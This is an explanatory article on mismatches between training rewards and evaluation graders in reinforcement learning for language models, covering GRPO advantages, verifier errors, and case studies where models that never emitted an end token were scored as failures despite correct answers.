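# When the training reward and the evaluation disagree about correct answers in reinforcement learning

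## How is a model rewarded in training, and how is it graded afterwards?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each output a number, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the models have learned to imitate text, mostly to improve them at mathematics, programming and other tasks where a computer can check the answer. During or after this training, they also measure what the model can do, often with different code. Training and evaluation therefore each have a rule for what counts as a correct answer, and the two rules can disagree. When they do, a successful run can be recorded as a failure. This happened in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025), where a small model learned to multiply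 but never ended its output.

### Tokens, stopping and decoding

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a digit, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small, older model that researchers still use for experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a prompt and the output so far, a language model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next.

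Training begins with next-token prediction. Developers feed the model existing text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a prompt $x$ and a target text $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the training minimises

$$-\sum_j \ln p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}),$$

where $y_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before position $j$. The sum is small when the model gives each actual token a high probability.

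The model's vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, which carries no text and marks the end of the output. The model has to produce it like any other token, by giving it enough probability in the right place. The lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on natural language processing, describe generation as a loop in which a program picks a token, appends it, gets new probabilities from the model and picks again. The loop ends when the end-of-sequence token appears or the output reaches a maximum length set by whoever runs the program. Cutting an output off at that length is called truncation. A truncated output may stop before the answer, or it may contain a complete, correct answer followed by unwanted text.

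The program can pick tokens by greedy decoding or by sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt in principle gives the same output every time. The *Transformers documentation* lists it as the default for Hugging Face's widely used open-source library. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

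The choice of decoding method can change a model's score a lot. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to compute the parity of a row of bits, meaning whether the number of ones is odd or even. In some runs, a quarter of the training examples wrote out the intermediate steps and the rest gave only the answer. When sampled at temperature 1, the trained models also wrote out the steps about a quarter of the time. They got those cases right and guessed on the rest, for an accuracy of $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 62.5\%$. Under greedy decoding, the same models always gave only the answer and scored about 50%, which is chance.

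A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. Developers keep many checkpoints and can start reinforcement learning from any of them. A checkpoint is immature if the model has not yet reliably learned the task, the answer format or when to stop generating.

### One round of reinforcement learning

Where a program can check the answers, the method goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Tsilivis and colleagues call it a guess-and-check procedure, which is a fair description of a single round:

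1. The training program takes a prompt from its collection, along with a reference answer that the model does not see.
2. The current model samples several outputs for that prompt. Each of them is a rollout.
3. A verifier, which is a piece of code or sometimes another model, compares each rollout with the reference answer and returns a reward, often 1 for correct and 0 for anything else.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights, making the rollouts with higher rewards more probable and the others less so.

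The next round starts from the changed model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run of 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 sampled outputs per question, so 512 rollouts went into every update. The sampling temperature was 1, and the length limit was 32,768 tokens for most of the run. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could find it. Verifiers and evaluations both depend on answer extraction, which means finding the final answer in a longer output.

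A verifier can be very short. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for a training tool, includes an example only a few lines long. The function searches the output for a boxed expression, compares the contents with the reference answer character by character, and returns 1.0 if they match and 0.0 if they don't. The algorithm receives only this number, with no information about why a rollout scored 0.

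### How rewards become an update

Many current systems turn rewards into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect, and judges each output against that estimate. GRPO saves the expense by using the other rollouts for the same prompt as the standard of comparison. If a group has $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, then rollout $i$ gets the advantage

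$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they spread around that mean.

Take a group of four in which the verifier accepts one rollout, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The accepted rollout lies 0.75 above it and the other three lie 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is

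$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2}{4}} \approx 0.433,$$

which makes the advantages $0.75 / 0.433 \approx 1.73$ for the accepted rollout and $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$ for each of the others. (Some software divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the root. A worked example in a course by Hugging Face follows that convention, under which the figures here would be 1.5 and −0.5.)

Every token in a rollout then receives that rollout's advantage, whether or not the token contributed to the answer. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. The original version of GRPO divides each token's contribution to the update by the length of the output. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and many versions penalize the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

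If all four rewards are 0, the mean is also 0 and every advantage is zero. Four rewards of 1 also give zero advantages. In both cases, the group contributes nothing to the update apart from any drift penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that the update depends on the spread of rewards within the group, however many rollouts were wrong. If the verifier accepts a share $p$ of a group, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when half the rollouts pass and zero when all or none do. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves that for right-or-wrong rewards this standard deviation is exactly the size of the training update.

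This matters most when success is rare. Suppose the verifier accepts 1% of a model's outputs on some prompt. A group of four, the size that Tsilivis and colleagues used, then receives only zero rewards about 96% of the time. The figure is about 85% for the groups of 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* and 53% for the groups of 64 that Shao and colleagues used. The share of outputs that are actually correct could be much higher than 1%, but this would not change the update, because the reward depends only on what the verifier accepts.

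### Two functions of the same output

The training reward $R(x, y)$ is the number that the verifier assigns to output $y$ for prompt $x$. The evaluation grader $E(x, y)$ marks an output right (1) or wrong (0) when someone measures the model. The grader is one part of the evaluation protocol, which also fixes the prompt, the decoding method, the length limit, the stopping rule and the way of extracting the answer. An evaluation can therefore differ from training because it makes the model produce a different $y$, as in the parity example. When we compare $R$ and $E$, we hold the output fixed and compare only the scores they assign to it.

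$R$ and $E$ can differ over something as trivial as how a number is written. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal as numbers but different as strings. If the reference answer is "1/2", and $R$ compares values while $E$ compares characters, an output of "0.5" earns the full reward in training but is marked wrong in the evaluation.

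Behind both functions stands the question of whether the answer really is correct. Gupta and Joshi accordingly separate the reward that the designer intends from the reward that the verifier emits. A false negative is a correct answer that gets a 0, and a false positive is a wrong answer that gets a 1. The same two terms apply to the evaluation grader, which gives four combinations of verdicts, each with two possible meanings:

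| Training reward $R$ | Evaluation grader $E$ | If the answer is correct | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | accepts | Training reinforces it and the score counts it | Two false positives: training reinforces an error and the score counts it as progress |
| accepts | rejects | False negative in $E$: training reinforces a correct answer and the score misses it | False positive in $R$: training reinforces an error and the score exposes it |
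| rejects | accepts | False negative in $R$: the score counts an answer that training fails to reinforce | False positive in $E$: the score is too high |
| rejects | rejects | Two false negatives: no reinforcement and no record | Both verdicts are right |

If $R$ and $E$ disagree about an output, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. They can also agree and both be wrong. If a developer uses the same faulty extraction code in both, $R$ and $E$ will never disagree, and correct answers will land in the bottom row of the table. When a reward has several components, such as the equal mix of accuracy and format rewards in *DeepSeek-R1*, "accepts" in the table refers to the component that checks correctness.

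### Unrecorded learning and blocked learning

Two of the errors in the table make a run look like a failure, and they have very different consequences for the model.

In the first case, $E$ rejects correct outputs that $R$ rewarded. In the earlier group of four rollouts, the verifier accepts the one correct rollout, which gets an advantage of 1.73 while the other three get −0.58 each, and the update makes the correct output more probable. Over many prompts, the model gets better at the task. But the evaluation grader returns 0 for every output, perhaps because it expects the answer in another place, so the accuracy curve stays flat. This is unrecorded learning, and it happened in the multiplication run. A corrected evaluation of the same checkpoint would show the improvement.

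In the second, $R$ itself marks correct answers as wrong. If the verifier gives the one correct rollout a 0, all four rewards are 0 and there is no update. If two of the four are correct and the verifier recognises only one, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 as before, but one of the rollouts with an advantage of −0.58 is now correct, and the update makes it less likely along with the wrong ones. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of verifiers for mathematics, describes this as training that penalises behaviour it should reward. The model can still learn from the correct answers that the verifier recognises. But if the verifier misses all of them, for example because the model always writes its answers in a form that the verifier cannot parse, learning may never start (blocked learning). Even a perfect evaluation grader would then correctly show that the model has not learned the task.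 Evaluating the model again cannot fix this, so someone has to repair the verifier and retrain the model.

Anyone who looks only at the evaluation score sees the same flat line in both cases.

### Why neither error raises an alarm

$R$ and $E$ take in text and return a number, so an output in the wrong format can get a score of 0 without raising an error. In the example function from Hugging Face, if an output has no box, the code compares an empty string with the reference answer, finds that they differ, and returns 0.0, even if the output contains the correct number. A wrong number inside a box also returns 0.0, and the rest of training cannot distinguish these cases. A truncated output doesn't raise an error either, because it is still text.

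A verifier's crashes can be treated differently from its verdicts if the two are recorded separately. *Where the Verifier Fails* records rejections and execution failures as different events, so that a verifier that crashes on a wrong answer gets no credit for rejecting it.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, an unguarded advantage formula would divide zero by zero, which could in principle reveal the problem. Programmers have guarded against this. The formula in Gupta and Joshi adds a small constant to the standard deviation, which makes the result zero, and the function documented in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* skips the normalisation when the standard deviation is exactly zero. These guards are necessary because such groups are common even with a correct verifier. But they also allow a run to continue to its last step without an error when the rewards are equal within every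 group.

Some of the evidence reaches the logs. Hugging Face's training tool records the share of truncated outputs and the share of samples whose group shows no spread in its rewards. According to its manual, no spread means that all answers to a prompt are correct or all are incorrect, but this is true only if the verifier is right. If the verifier rejects correct answers, a group with both correct and incorrect answers can also show no spread. Both figures are part of a long list, and they help only if somebody looks at them and has a reason to be suspicious. A low score is seldom reason enough, because reinforcement learning often does fail on tasks that are too hard or from checkpoints that are too early. This kind of error is a silent failure, meaning that the record of the run is wrong but raises no error and looks like an ordinary result.

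## What happened in the multiplication experiment?

Tsilivis and colleagues wanted to explain why reinforcement learning improves models already trained with next-token prediction. Most of their paper, first posted in October 2025 and published at ICLR 2026, is about parity. They then tried the same procedure on a harder task, multiplying two numbers with four, five or seven digits each. The runs that the evaluation wrongly recorded as failures used four-digit numbers.

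### The training examples

The models used the GPT-2 architecture, with 124 million weights, and started from random values, so everything they learned came from the training examples. Each example contained a multiplication problem, the working (if any), the marker `####`, and the answer, in that order. All numbers were written with their digits reversed, because earlier research had found that reversed inputs help this kind of model with arithmetic.

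The paper prints one four-digit example, which looks like this when taken apart:

| Part of the string | In normal order | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `5 6 3 2 * 7 4 3 4` | 2365 × 4347 | the problem |
| `5 5 5 6 1` | 16,555 | 2365 × 7 |
| `0 0 6 4 9 0` | 94,600 | 2365 × 40 |
| `( 5 5 1 1 1 1 )` | 111,155 | total so far |
| `0 0 5 9 0 7 0` | 709,500 | 2365 × 300 |
| `( 5 5 6 0 2 8 0 )` | 820,655 | total so far |
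| `0 0 0 0 6 4 9 0` | 9,460,000 | 2365 × 4000 |
| `#### 5 5 6 0 8 2 0 1` | 10,280,655 | the answer |

This is the method that children learn in school, with a running total after each new line. (The caption in the paper gives the problem as 2365 × 4374. This is a misprint, since only 4347 fits the digits in the string, the working and the answer.)

Only some of the examples included the working, a share that Tsilivis and colleagues call $p_{\text{cot}}$ ("cot" stands for chain of thought, the usual name for written-out reasoning). At $p_{\text{cot}} = 0.5$, half of the examples show the working and the other half go straight from the problem to the marker. In the four-digit task, the long format takes 59 tokens and the short one takes 13. The difference of 46 equals the number of digits, brackets and plus signs in the working above.

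Each training set had 808,000 examples, and the four-digit models went through theirs 15 times. The researchers trained three models per setting, each with a different random seed. They measured accuracy on 1,000 pairs of numbers that the model had not seen. The training set covered only about 1% of the 80 to 100 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers (the total depends on whether leading zeros are allowed), so a model has to calculate to do well on the test pairs.

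### What the models could do before reinforcement learning

When every example showed the working, the models quickly learned to multiply from next-token prediction alone. When few examples did, accuracy under greedy decoding stayed close to 0% throughout next-token training, but in some of these runs accuracy under sampling at temperature 1 jumped to about $p_{\text{cot}}$. As in the parity runs, these models wrote out the working about as often as the training examples did. They were right when they wrote it out and guessed when they didn't. Tsilivis and colleagues put the chance of guessing the product of two $n$-digit numbers at $10^{-2n}$, or one in a hundred million for four digits.

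The format of the examples explains why greedy decoding hides this skill. Right after the problem, a long example continues with a digit and a short one with the marker. A model that has learned these proportions gives the digit a probability of about $p_{\text{cot}}$ and the marker about $1 - p_{\text{cot}}$. Below $p_{\text{cot}} = 0.5$ the marker is more probable, so under greedy decoding the model always skips the working and guesses. At 0.5 the two are nearly tied, and a small change in the weights can switch the model from one format to the other. This fits the unstable behaviour the researchers saw under greedy decoding near a threshold close to 0.5. The runs with the wrong record come from this setting.

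### The reward and the training runs

The researchers saved checkpoints during next-token prediction and started GRPO from several of them. They sampled four rollouts per problem at temperature 1 and did not penalize the model for drifting from a reference copy. One run took about three and a half hours on a single GPU.

The reward was 1 if the tokens after `####` matched the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. According to a footnote, this required a "complete number match", so an answer with seven of eight digits correct received a reward of 0. The working was not graded.

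A checkpoint that can already multiply by writing out the working gets plenty of signal from this reward. If it writes the working half the time and is always right when it does, the verifier accepts about half of its rollouts. All four rollouts in a group then get the same reward only $2 \times 0.5^4 = 12.5\%$ of the time, and the other groups all contribute to the update. If a checkpoint has not yet learned the working, nearly all its rewards are 0, so the update changes it very little.

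In most settings, accuracy rose quickly and the outputs got longer if the checkpoint had already learned something about the task. With five-digit numbers and $p_{\text{cot}} = 0.25$, accuracy under greedy decoding rose from about 0% to 100%. In the four-digit task, at least one checkpoint succeeded for each value of $p_{\text{cot}}$.

Neural networks often train with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to make it more robust. By default, Hugging Face's training library left dropout on while the model generated its rollouts, and the models produced no correct answers, even in the first round. Tsilivis and colleagues had to write code to turn it off during generation. The reward correctly returned 0 for the rollouts generated with dropout on, although the same weights could produce correct answers with it off. In the runs at $p_{\text{cot}} = 0.5$, the outputs contained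 correct answers, and the problem was how they were marked.

### Right answers that scored zero

Reinforcement learning often failed when it started from an early checkpoint, and some early checkpoints at $p_{\text{cot}} = 0.5$ at first seemed to be further examples. Tsilivis and colleagues then found that the cause was "a slight mismatch between our evaluation protocol and the reward function". The models had learned to answer the multiplication problems correctly but not to stop afterwards, so they kept producing tokens until they hit the length limit. The evaluation code marked these outputs wrong, and the results counted the runs as failures.

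Three invented outputs for 2365 × 4347 show how the two rules can disagree. They omit any working before the marker, since neither rule depends on it.

| Output from the marker onwards | Correct digits? | Ended? | Training reward | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `#### 5 5 6 0 8 2 0 1`, then the end-of-sequence token | yes | yes | 1 | right |
| `#### 5 5 6 0 8 2 0 1 7 7 3 0 …`, up to the length limit | yes | no | 1 | wrong |
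| `#### 5 5 6 0 9 2 0 1`, then the end-of-sequence token | no | yes | 0 | wrong |

The output in the last row gives the product as 10,290,655, which is 10,000 too large, as if the model had made a mistake in one column. The evaluation scores it the same as the output with the correct product and no ending. A model that answered all 1,000 test problems correctly but never ended its outputs would score 0%, the same as a model that got every problem wrong.

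The training reward must have given credit to the outputs that ran on, because otherwise it would have agreed with the evaluation. GRPO therefore made these outputs more likely, which makes this a case of unrecorded learning.

The description of the reward needs some interpretation. If the code had compared everything after the marker with the reference answer, it would have rejected an output with extra tokens. So it must have ignored whatever followed the answer, perhaps by comparing only as many tokens as the reference answer has. Tsilivis and colleagues use a similar convention in the mathematical part of the December 2025 version, where a sequence can count as equal to a shorter one if it starts with that shorter sequence. They don't say whether the multiplication reward worked the same way.

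They also don't say which rule in the evaluation rejected the outputs. The evaluation could have compared the whole text after the marker with the answer, read the answer from the end of the output, or required an end-of-sequence token. The output in the middle row is wrong under any of these rules. This disagreement could not arise in the parity experiments, because the reward and the evaluation both read the token just before the end-of-sequence token.

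### The clue in the response lengths

The researchers plotted accuracy and, below it, average output length, both measured with greedy decoding. They point out that outputs were much longer on average for the affected checkpoints than for the others.

A model that guesses without writing out the working and then stops produces 13 tokens. A model that writes out the working and then stops produces 59, whether or not the result is correct. If every output followed one of these two formats, the average would be between 13 and 59, so a higher average is suspicious. It means that at least some outputs were longer than any training example.

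In this experiment, longer outputs usually accompany success, because reinforcement learning moves the model from the short format to the long one. Someone who expects this could see the rising length curve of a model that never stops and think training is going well. The warning sign is accuracy near zero together with outputs longer than the long format.

Even this combination doesn't show that the answers are correct. At the start of next-token prediction, all the models produced very long outputs because they had not yet learned to use the end-of-sequence token, and they couldn't multiply yet either. On the plot, a model that writes nonsense up to the length limit looks the same as one that writes the correct product and then nonsense. To tell them apart, someone has to read some outputs or mark them again with a rule that ignores the missing ending. Tsilivis and colleagues report their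 finding but not which of these checks they used.

### How much is known about the case

The account is only a few sentences in an appendix, under miscellaneous observations, and the researchers introduce it as an anecdote. They say that "some" checkpoints were affected, but not how many. They don't show any of the outputs or state the length limit. Most importantly, they give no corrected accuracy, so "correct answers" could mean that a model solved nearly all of the 1,000 test problems or that it solved a good part of them. The test set was large enough to distinguish these cases, because the standard error of the measured accuracy is only about 1.6 percentage points when the true accuracy is 50%, and smaller when it is near 0% or 100%. The December 2025 version and the conference version use the same wording, and both refer to a plot that still shows the failures.

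The plot allows a guess about how common the problem was. In the corresponding plot for five-digit numbers, each point is the median of three runs with different random seeds. If the four-digit plot also shows medians of three runs, a point near zero means that at least two runs from that checkpoint scored near zero, so a single unlucky seed is unlikely to be the cause. But the other runs could have failed for ordinary reasons, so we can't tell from this how many were mismarked.

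Published code could fill some of these gaps, but the paper's reproducibility statement doesn't link to any of the researchers' own. It does say where the data and the code for next-token prediction came from. Both build on the public repository for *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), in which Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained models to do without written-out working. According to the README of that repository, *Internalize CoT Step by Step*, its data format uses GPT-2's end-of-text token, which normally ends an output, as a separator. The printed example in the multiplication paper has a double bar there instead. For their online demo, Deng and colleagues replaced the token with an equals sign so that the demo would work with Hugging Face's standard generation code. It is unknown whether any of this formatting carried over to the multiplication experiment, and the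 README doesn't explain how the evaluation marked an answer without an ending.

The researchers found the error in their own results and had no obvious reason to invent it, so the evidence is good enough to establish what kind of error occurred, but not how far the evaluation understated accuracy.

### Does a correct answer without an ending count?

It is debatable whether the models should have failed the evaluation. They had arguably learned to multiply, as any sensible stopping rule would have shown, but never finishing an answer is arguably a real defect.

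The argument for counting the answers is that they are hard to produce by accident. Some digits of a product are easy to get. The last one, for example, depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. But a model can't get all eight digits right on a large share of unseen problems by luck, so a model that does has carried out the calculation, regardless of what it writes afterwards.

A stopping rule would also add very little. The program could cut the output eight digits after the marker, but this rule is the same for every problem and contains no information about the numbers in it. The model would still have to produce the whole product of 2365 × 4347.

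This argument depends on the answers having a fixed width. The product of two four-digit numbers can have seven digits (1000 × 1000 = 1,000,000) or eight (9999 × 9999 = 99,980,001). If the shorter products had only seven digits in the training examples, a program that always cut after eight would include an unwanted digit in some answers, and cutting in the right place would require some information about the product. The example in the paper suggests that this was not a problem. Its intermediate results are padded with zeros to a fixed width, such as `0 0 6 4 9 0` for 94,600, and the answers probably are too.

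The case against is that the digits are written in reverse, so anything added at the end of an answer becomes the front of the number. In the invented output that runs on, the digits `5 5 6 0 8 2 0 1 7 7` would read 7,710,280,655. The correct digits are in the correct places, but a reader who doesn't know that the answer has eight places can't tell that the last two digits don't belong to it. The paper doesn't describe the extra tokens. If they were something other than digits, such as another marker, the objection is weaker because the reader could still see where the number ends.

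The models were also supposed to learn to end their output. An untrained network's outputs are endless, and the models had to learn to stop at one of the two lengths in the training data, which most of them did. When a model doesn't stop, every answer uses up the full length limit, and any program that waits for the end-of-sequence token waits until the cut-off. In multiplication, a simple rule can repair the output afterwards. This is much harder for a task whose answers have no fixed length, where a model that keeps writing may contradict a correct answer.

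Someone who chooses a stopping rule after seeing the outputs could also make it so lenient that almost any model looks competent. For example, a grader that searched the whole output for the correct product would also reward a model that wrote down one candidate after another. Taking the first eight digits after the first marker avoids this because the model gets only one attempt. The same rule would have to apply to every checkpoint, including those that seemed to succeed, because otherwise the comparison between early and late checkpoints would favour the ones that were graded again.

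Most of the disagreement arose because the two rules measured different things. The reward checked whether the correct digits followed the marker. The evaluation checked whether the model had produced the correct answer and had also finished. An affected model could therefore pass the first check and fail the second, and both results would be accurate. The mistake was to treat the evaluation result as a measure of multiplication alone.

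The researchers plotted accuracy because they wanted to know whether reinforcement learning from a given checkpoint leads to a model that can multiply numbers it has not seen. For this purpose, it was wrong to record these checkpoints as failures, and the researchers acknowledge this when they write that the checkpoints only "seemingly" failed. Someone who wanted to use the same model as a calculator, with no extra code around it, would have been right to call it a failure. It might have worked well with a rule that cut every output after eight digits, but how well depends on the corrected accuracy, which the paper doesn't give.

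## Why do some models not know when to stop?

The multiplication models wrote a correct product and kept going because the end-of-sequence token was not the most probable next token after the last digit. Models learn to produce this token through next-token prediction. Even before reinforcement learning begins, mistakes in the training data, the training code or the generation software can prevent a model from stopping when it should.

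### How a model learns to stop

Developers put an end token after each complete training text. The loss, which is the sum that next-token prediction minimises, then contains one extra term,

$$-\ln p(\text{end} \mid x, y),$$

where $y$ is the whole target text. The term is small only if the model gives the end token a high probability once the text is complete.

The other positions in the text matter too. At every position, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The derivative of the loss with respect to the end token's score is

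$$\begin{cases} p(\text{end}) - 1 & \text{where the text ends,} \\ p(\text{end}) & \text{everywhere else.} \end{cases}$$

Training raises the end token's score at the true ending and lowers it at every other position, because these changes lower the loss. If an output has 100 tokens including the end token, training raises the score at one position and lowers it at the other 99. The model has to learn what distinguishes that one position from the rest.

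An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives the end token a probability of about 0.002%, so it has about a 0.2% chance of stopping within 100 sampled tokens. A checkpoint with little training may not do much better. Greedy decoding can also hide a partly learned ending, as it hid the written-out working. If the end token has a probability of 40% after the answer and some digit has 45%, sampling stops there 40% of the time, while greedy decoding always picks the digit and continues.

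In *Not All Tokens Matter Equally*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how the end token's probability depends on whether the training objective includes it. They kept the weights of an existing medical image description model fixed and trained small added modules to write chest X-ray reports. Most of each report is stock phrases, and the end token occurs only once. The model gave the end token little probability where the reference report ended when the objective left it out, but the probability peaked there when the objective included it.

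On one of their two datasets, however, this peak hardly changed the length of the reports. The average stayed at about 75 words, roughly 24 more than in the reference reports. It fell to 46 words only when Wu and colleagues gave the end token five times the weight of an ordinary token. The reports were then 5 words too short on average, and the share that fell short by more than five words rose from 9% to 45%. A model can therefore stop too late even when every training example includes its ending, and giving the end token more weight can make it stop too early. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captions, reviews earlier findings that translation models stopped too early and that captioning models ran on after training on long captions.

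Some researchers have deliberately trained networks without an end token. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) compares networks trained with and without it on outputs longer than any in the training data. The networks trained without it did better, apparently because learning to predict the ending makes a network track length in a way that fails on longer outputs. But the experiment made every output the correct length, so it tested only the content. A network trained this way would need some other method to determine where each output ends.

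### Endings that the training never counts

Training code can mask chosen positions, which means excluding them from the loss. The model still reads the token at a masked position as context for later tokens, but it isn't trained to predict it. If the code masks the end token, it removes the only loss term that raises that token's score, while all the other positions continue to lower it. Further training can therefore make a model that could already stop lose that ability.

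Developers can mask the endings by accident because of padding. Training programs process several texts at once as a rectangular block, so they fill out the shorter texts with a padding token. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, assigns probability one to the padding token at every position after the end token. The model has nothing to learn from padding, so the program masks it.

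Some models come without a padding token, and developers often use the end token instead. Whether this does any harm depends on how the program finds the filler that it has to mask:

| Set-up | Text | Real end token | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate padding token | counted | counted | masked |
| End token as filler; the program masks every end token | counted | masked | masked |
| End token as filler; the program masks only the positions it filled | counted | counted | masked |

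In the second set-up, the model never learns to predict the end token. The data contain one everywhere it belongs, so inspecting them won't reveal the problem.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) describe the padding error from experience in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They reproduced an early OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, supplies the reward. The error occurs before reinforcement learning, when the model learns to imitate summaries written by people. Huang and colleagues say it is common practice to use the end token for padding as well, but they advise against it because the resulting model "would often continue to sample summary texts without stopping". They used a separate padding token, and their final models always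 learned to end their summaries. They don't report how often a model ran on when the end token was also used for padding, so the evidence for this error is a clear mechanism and practical experience, without a measured comparison.

*Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) avoids using the end token as padding for the same reason, and uses a reserved token or the unknown-text token instead. An old version of Hugging Face's *Supervised Fine-tuning Trainer*, the manual for a tool that trains models on example answers, also tells users to keep the padding and end tokens different. According to the current manual, *SFT Trainer*, the tool uses the end token as padding if the model has no padding token, and it ignores padding in the loss. This is safe in the third set-up of the table and harmful in the second.

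Truncation can also remove the end token before the loss is computed. By default, the current tool keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each training text, so any longer text loses its end token. If most examples exceed the limit, the model is trained on few endings.

### How a masked end token nearly halved a reasoning score

The best evidence on how a masked end token affects a score comes from *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026). The three Baidu researchers continued next-token prediction on a partly trained model for another 200 billion tokens, of which half were general text, 30% mathematics and 20% code. They measured the model on 16 benchmarks before and after.

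Fifteen scores rose. The smallest relative gain was on PIQA, a test of physical common sense (78.13 to 79.16), and the largest was on a set of mathematics problems (29.52 to 43.04). The only score that fell was on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning puzzles, where the model went from 47.27 to 25.14. One BBH puzzle gives a chain of statements about who is telling the truth and asks whether the last speaker is.

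After the extra training, the score on multiple-choice questions also fell by more than half, from 47.48 to 21.18. Damage to the model's ability to reason in several steps was the natural explanation for the lower scores, but it did not obviously explain this drop, since the model only had to name one of a few options. The grader required an exact match on about 94% of the questions, so Li and colleagues went through the outputs for the 5,545 questions that were multiple-choice or had answers from a fixed set.

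The grader receives only the filtered response, which is what remains of an output after answer extraction. Before the extra training, the median filtered response had 3 characters, enough for "(A)". Afterwards the median was 96 characters, and a tenth of the responses had more than 1,900. In one case, the model correctly answered "Yes" and then output the address and title of a page from an investment forum. About 60% of the unwanted continuations began with a marker that opens a new web document in Baidu's training data.

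The researchers then checked whether each filtered response began with the correct answer, whatever came after it. The share that did rose from 50.39% to 69.25%, but the grader accepted only 37.34% of these responses, compared with 99.82% before.

The training data had the end token correctly placed between documents. It made up 0.1% of all tokens, or about 200 million endings, but the training code masked the loss on every one. This probably also explains the web addresses. A model that detects the end of a text but has learned not to produce the end token may instead produce what usually comes next in the data, the start of another document.

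Li and colleagues repeated the training from the same starting point with the loss on the end token restored. They kept the data, architecture, optimiser and all other settings the same.

| | Before the extra training | After, end token masked | After, end token counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH score, all questions | 47.27 | 25.14 | 66.44 |
| Audited questions: response begins with the correct answer | 50.39% | 69.25% | 69.31% |
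| Share of these that the grader accepts | 99.82% | 37.34% | 99.69% |
| Accuracy on the audited questions | 50.30% | 25.86% | 69.09% |
| Median length of the filtered response, in characters | 3 | 96 | 3 |

On the audited questions, accuracy is the product of the two rows above it. For the model with the masked end token, $0.6925 \times 0.3734 \approx 0.2586$. The first factor is how often the model reaches the correct answer, and the second is how often it then stops. The first had risen but the second had fallen sharply, so measured accuracy fell even though the model reached the correct answer more often. The same 200 billion tokens raised the BBH score by 19 points when the end token was counted, but appeared to lower it by 22 when the token was masked.

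The models in the second and third columns trained on the same 200 billion tokens, and the masked end token was the only planned difference between them. If the data had damaged the models' reasoning, the model in the third column should have scored as badly as the one in the second, but it scored 41 points higher. The first two columns alone could not have identified the cause, because training on that much data changes many things about a model at once. For example, the data might have contained too much code, or the model might have forgotten something.

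Nearly all of the recovery came from stopping, not from the model getting better at solving puzzles. If learning to predict endings had improved its puzzle solving, more responses should have begun with the correct answer, but the prefix rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points, or about three questions out of 5,545.

The prefix test can count wrong answers as correct. One output that Li and colleagues print gives the answer "(A) and (B)", which begins with the reference answer, "(A)", but is wrong. Such cases can't have been common in the repaired model, because the grader accepted 99.69% of its matching responses under the strict rule. For the model with the masked end token, the rate of 69.25% is an upper limit, although the almost identical rate after the repair suggests that it is close to the true rate. The same test can serve as a routine check on other runs.

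The missing endings may also have lowered scores that seemed normal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the extra training had raised the score from 28.05 to 32.32. With the end token counted, the score rose further to 42.07, or 16 more problems solved. Some other scores changed little or fell by less than one point. Evaluators often score tests such as PIQA by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the listed answers. The model then generates no text, so it doesn't need to know when to stop, which may be why most of the benchmarks showed no sign of the fault.

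The researchers tested only one training pipeline and reported results for one model per recipe. Chance differences between runs could explain a point or two on a benchmark, but are unlikely to explain 41 points. The damage from the same mistake elsewhere would depend on the grader. A grader that ignored everything after the first answer would have shown the improvement from the start.

This case concerns pre-training, the stage of next-token prediction on large amounts of text. It involved no reinforcement learning, so there was no verifier or training reward. The disagreement was between a loss that did not require an ending and an evaluation grader that did. The case is good evidence that a missing ending can hide a real gain in ability, but we can't infer from it how reinforcement learning would change a model with this fault.

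### When the software checks for the wrong token

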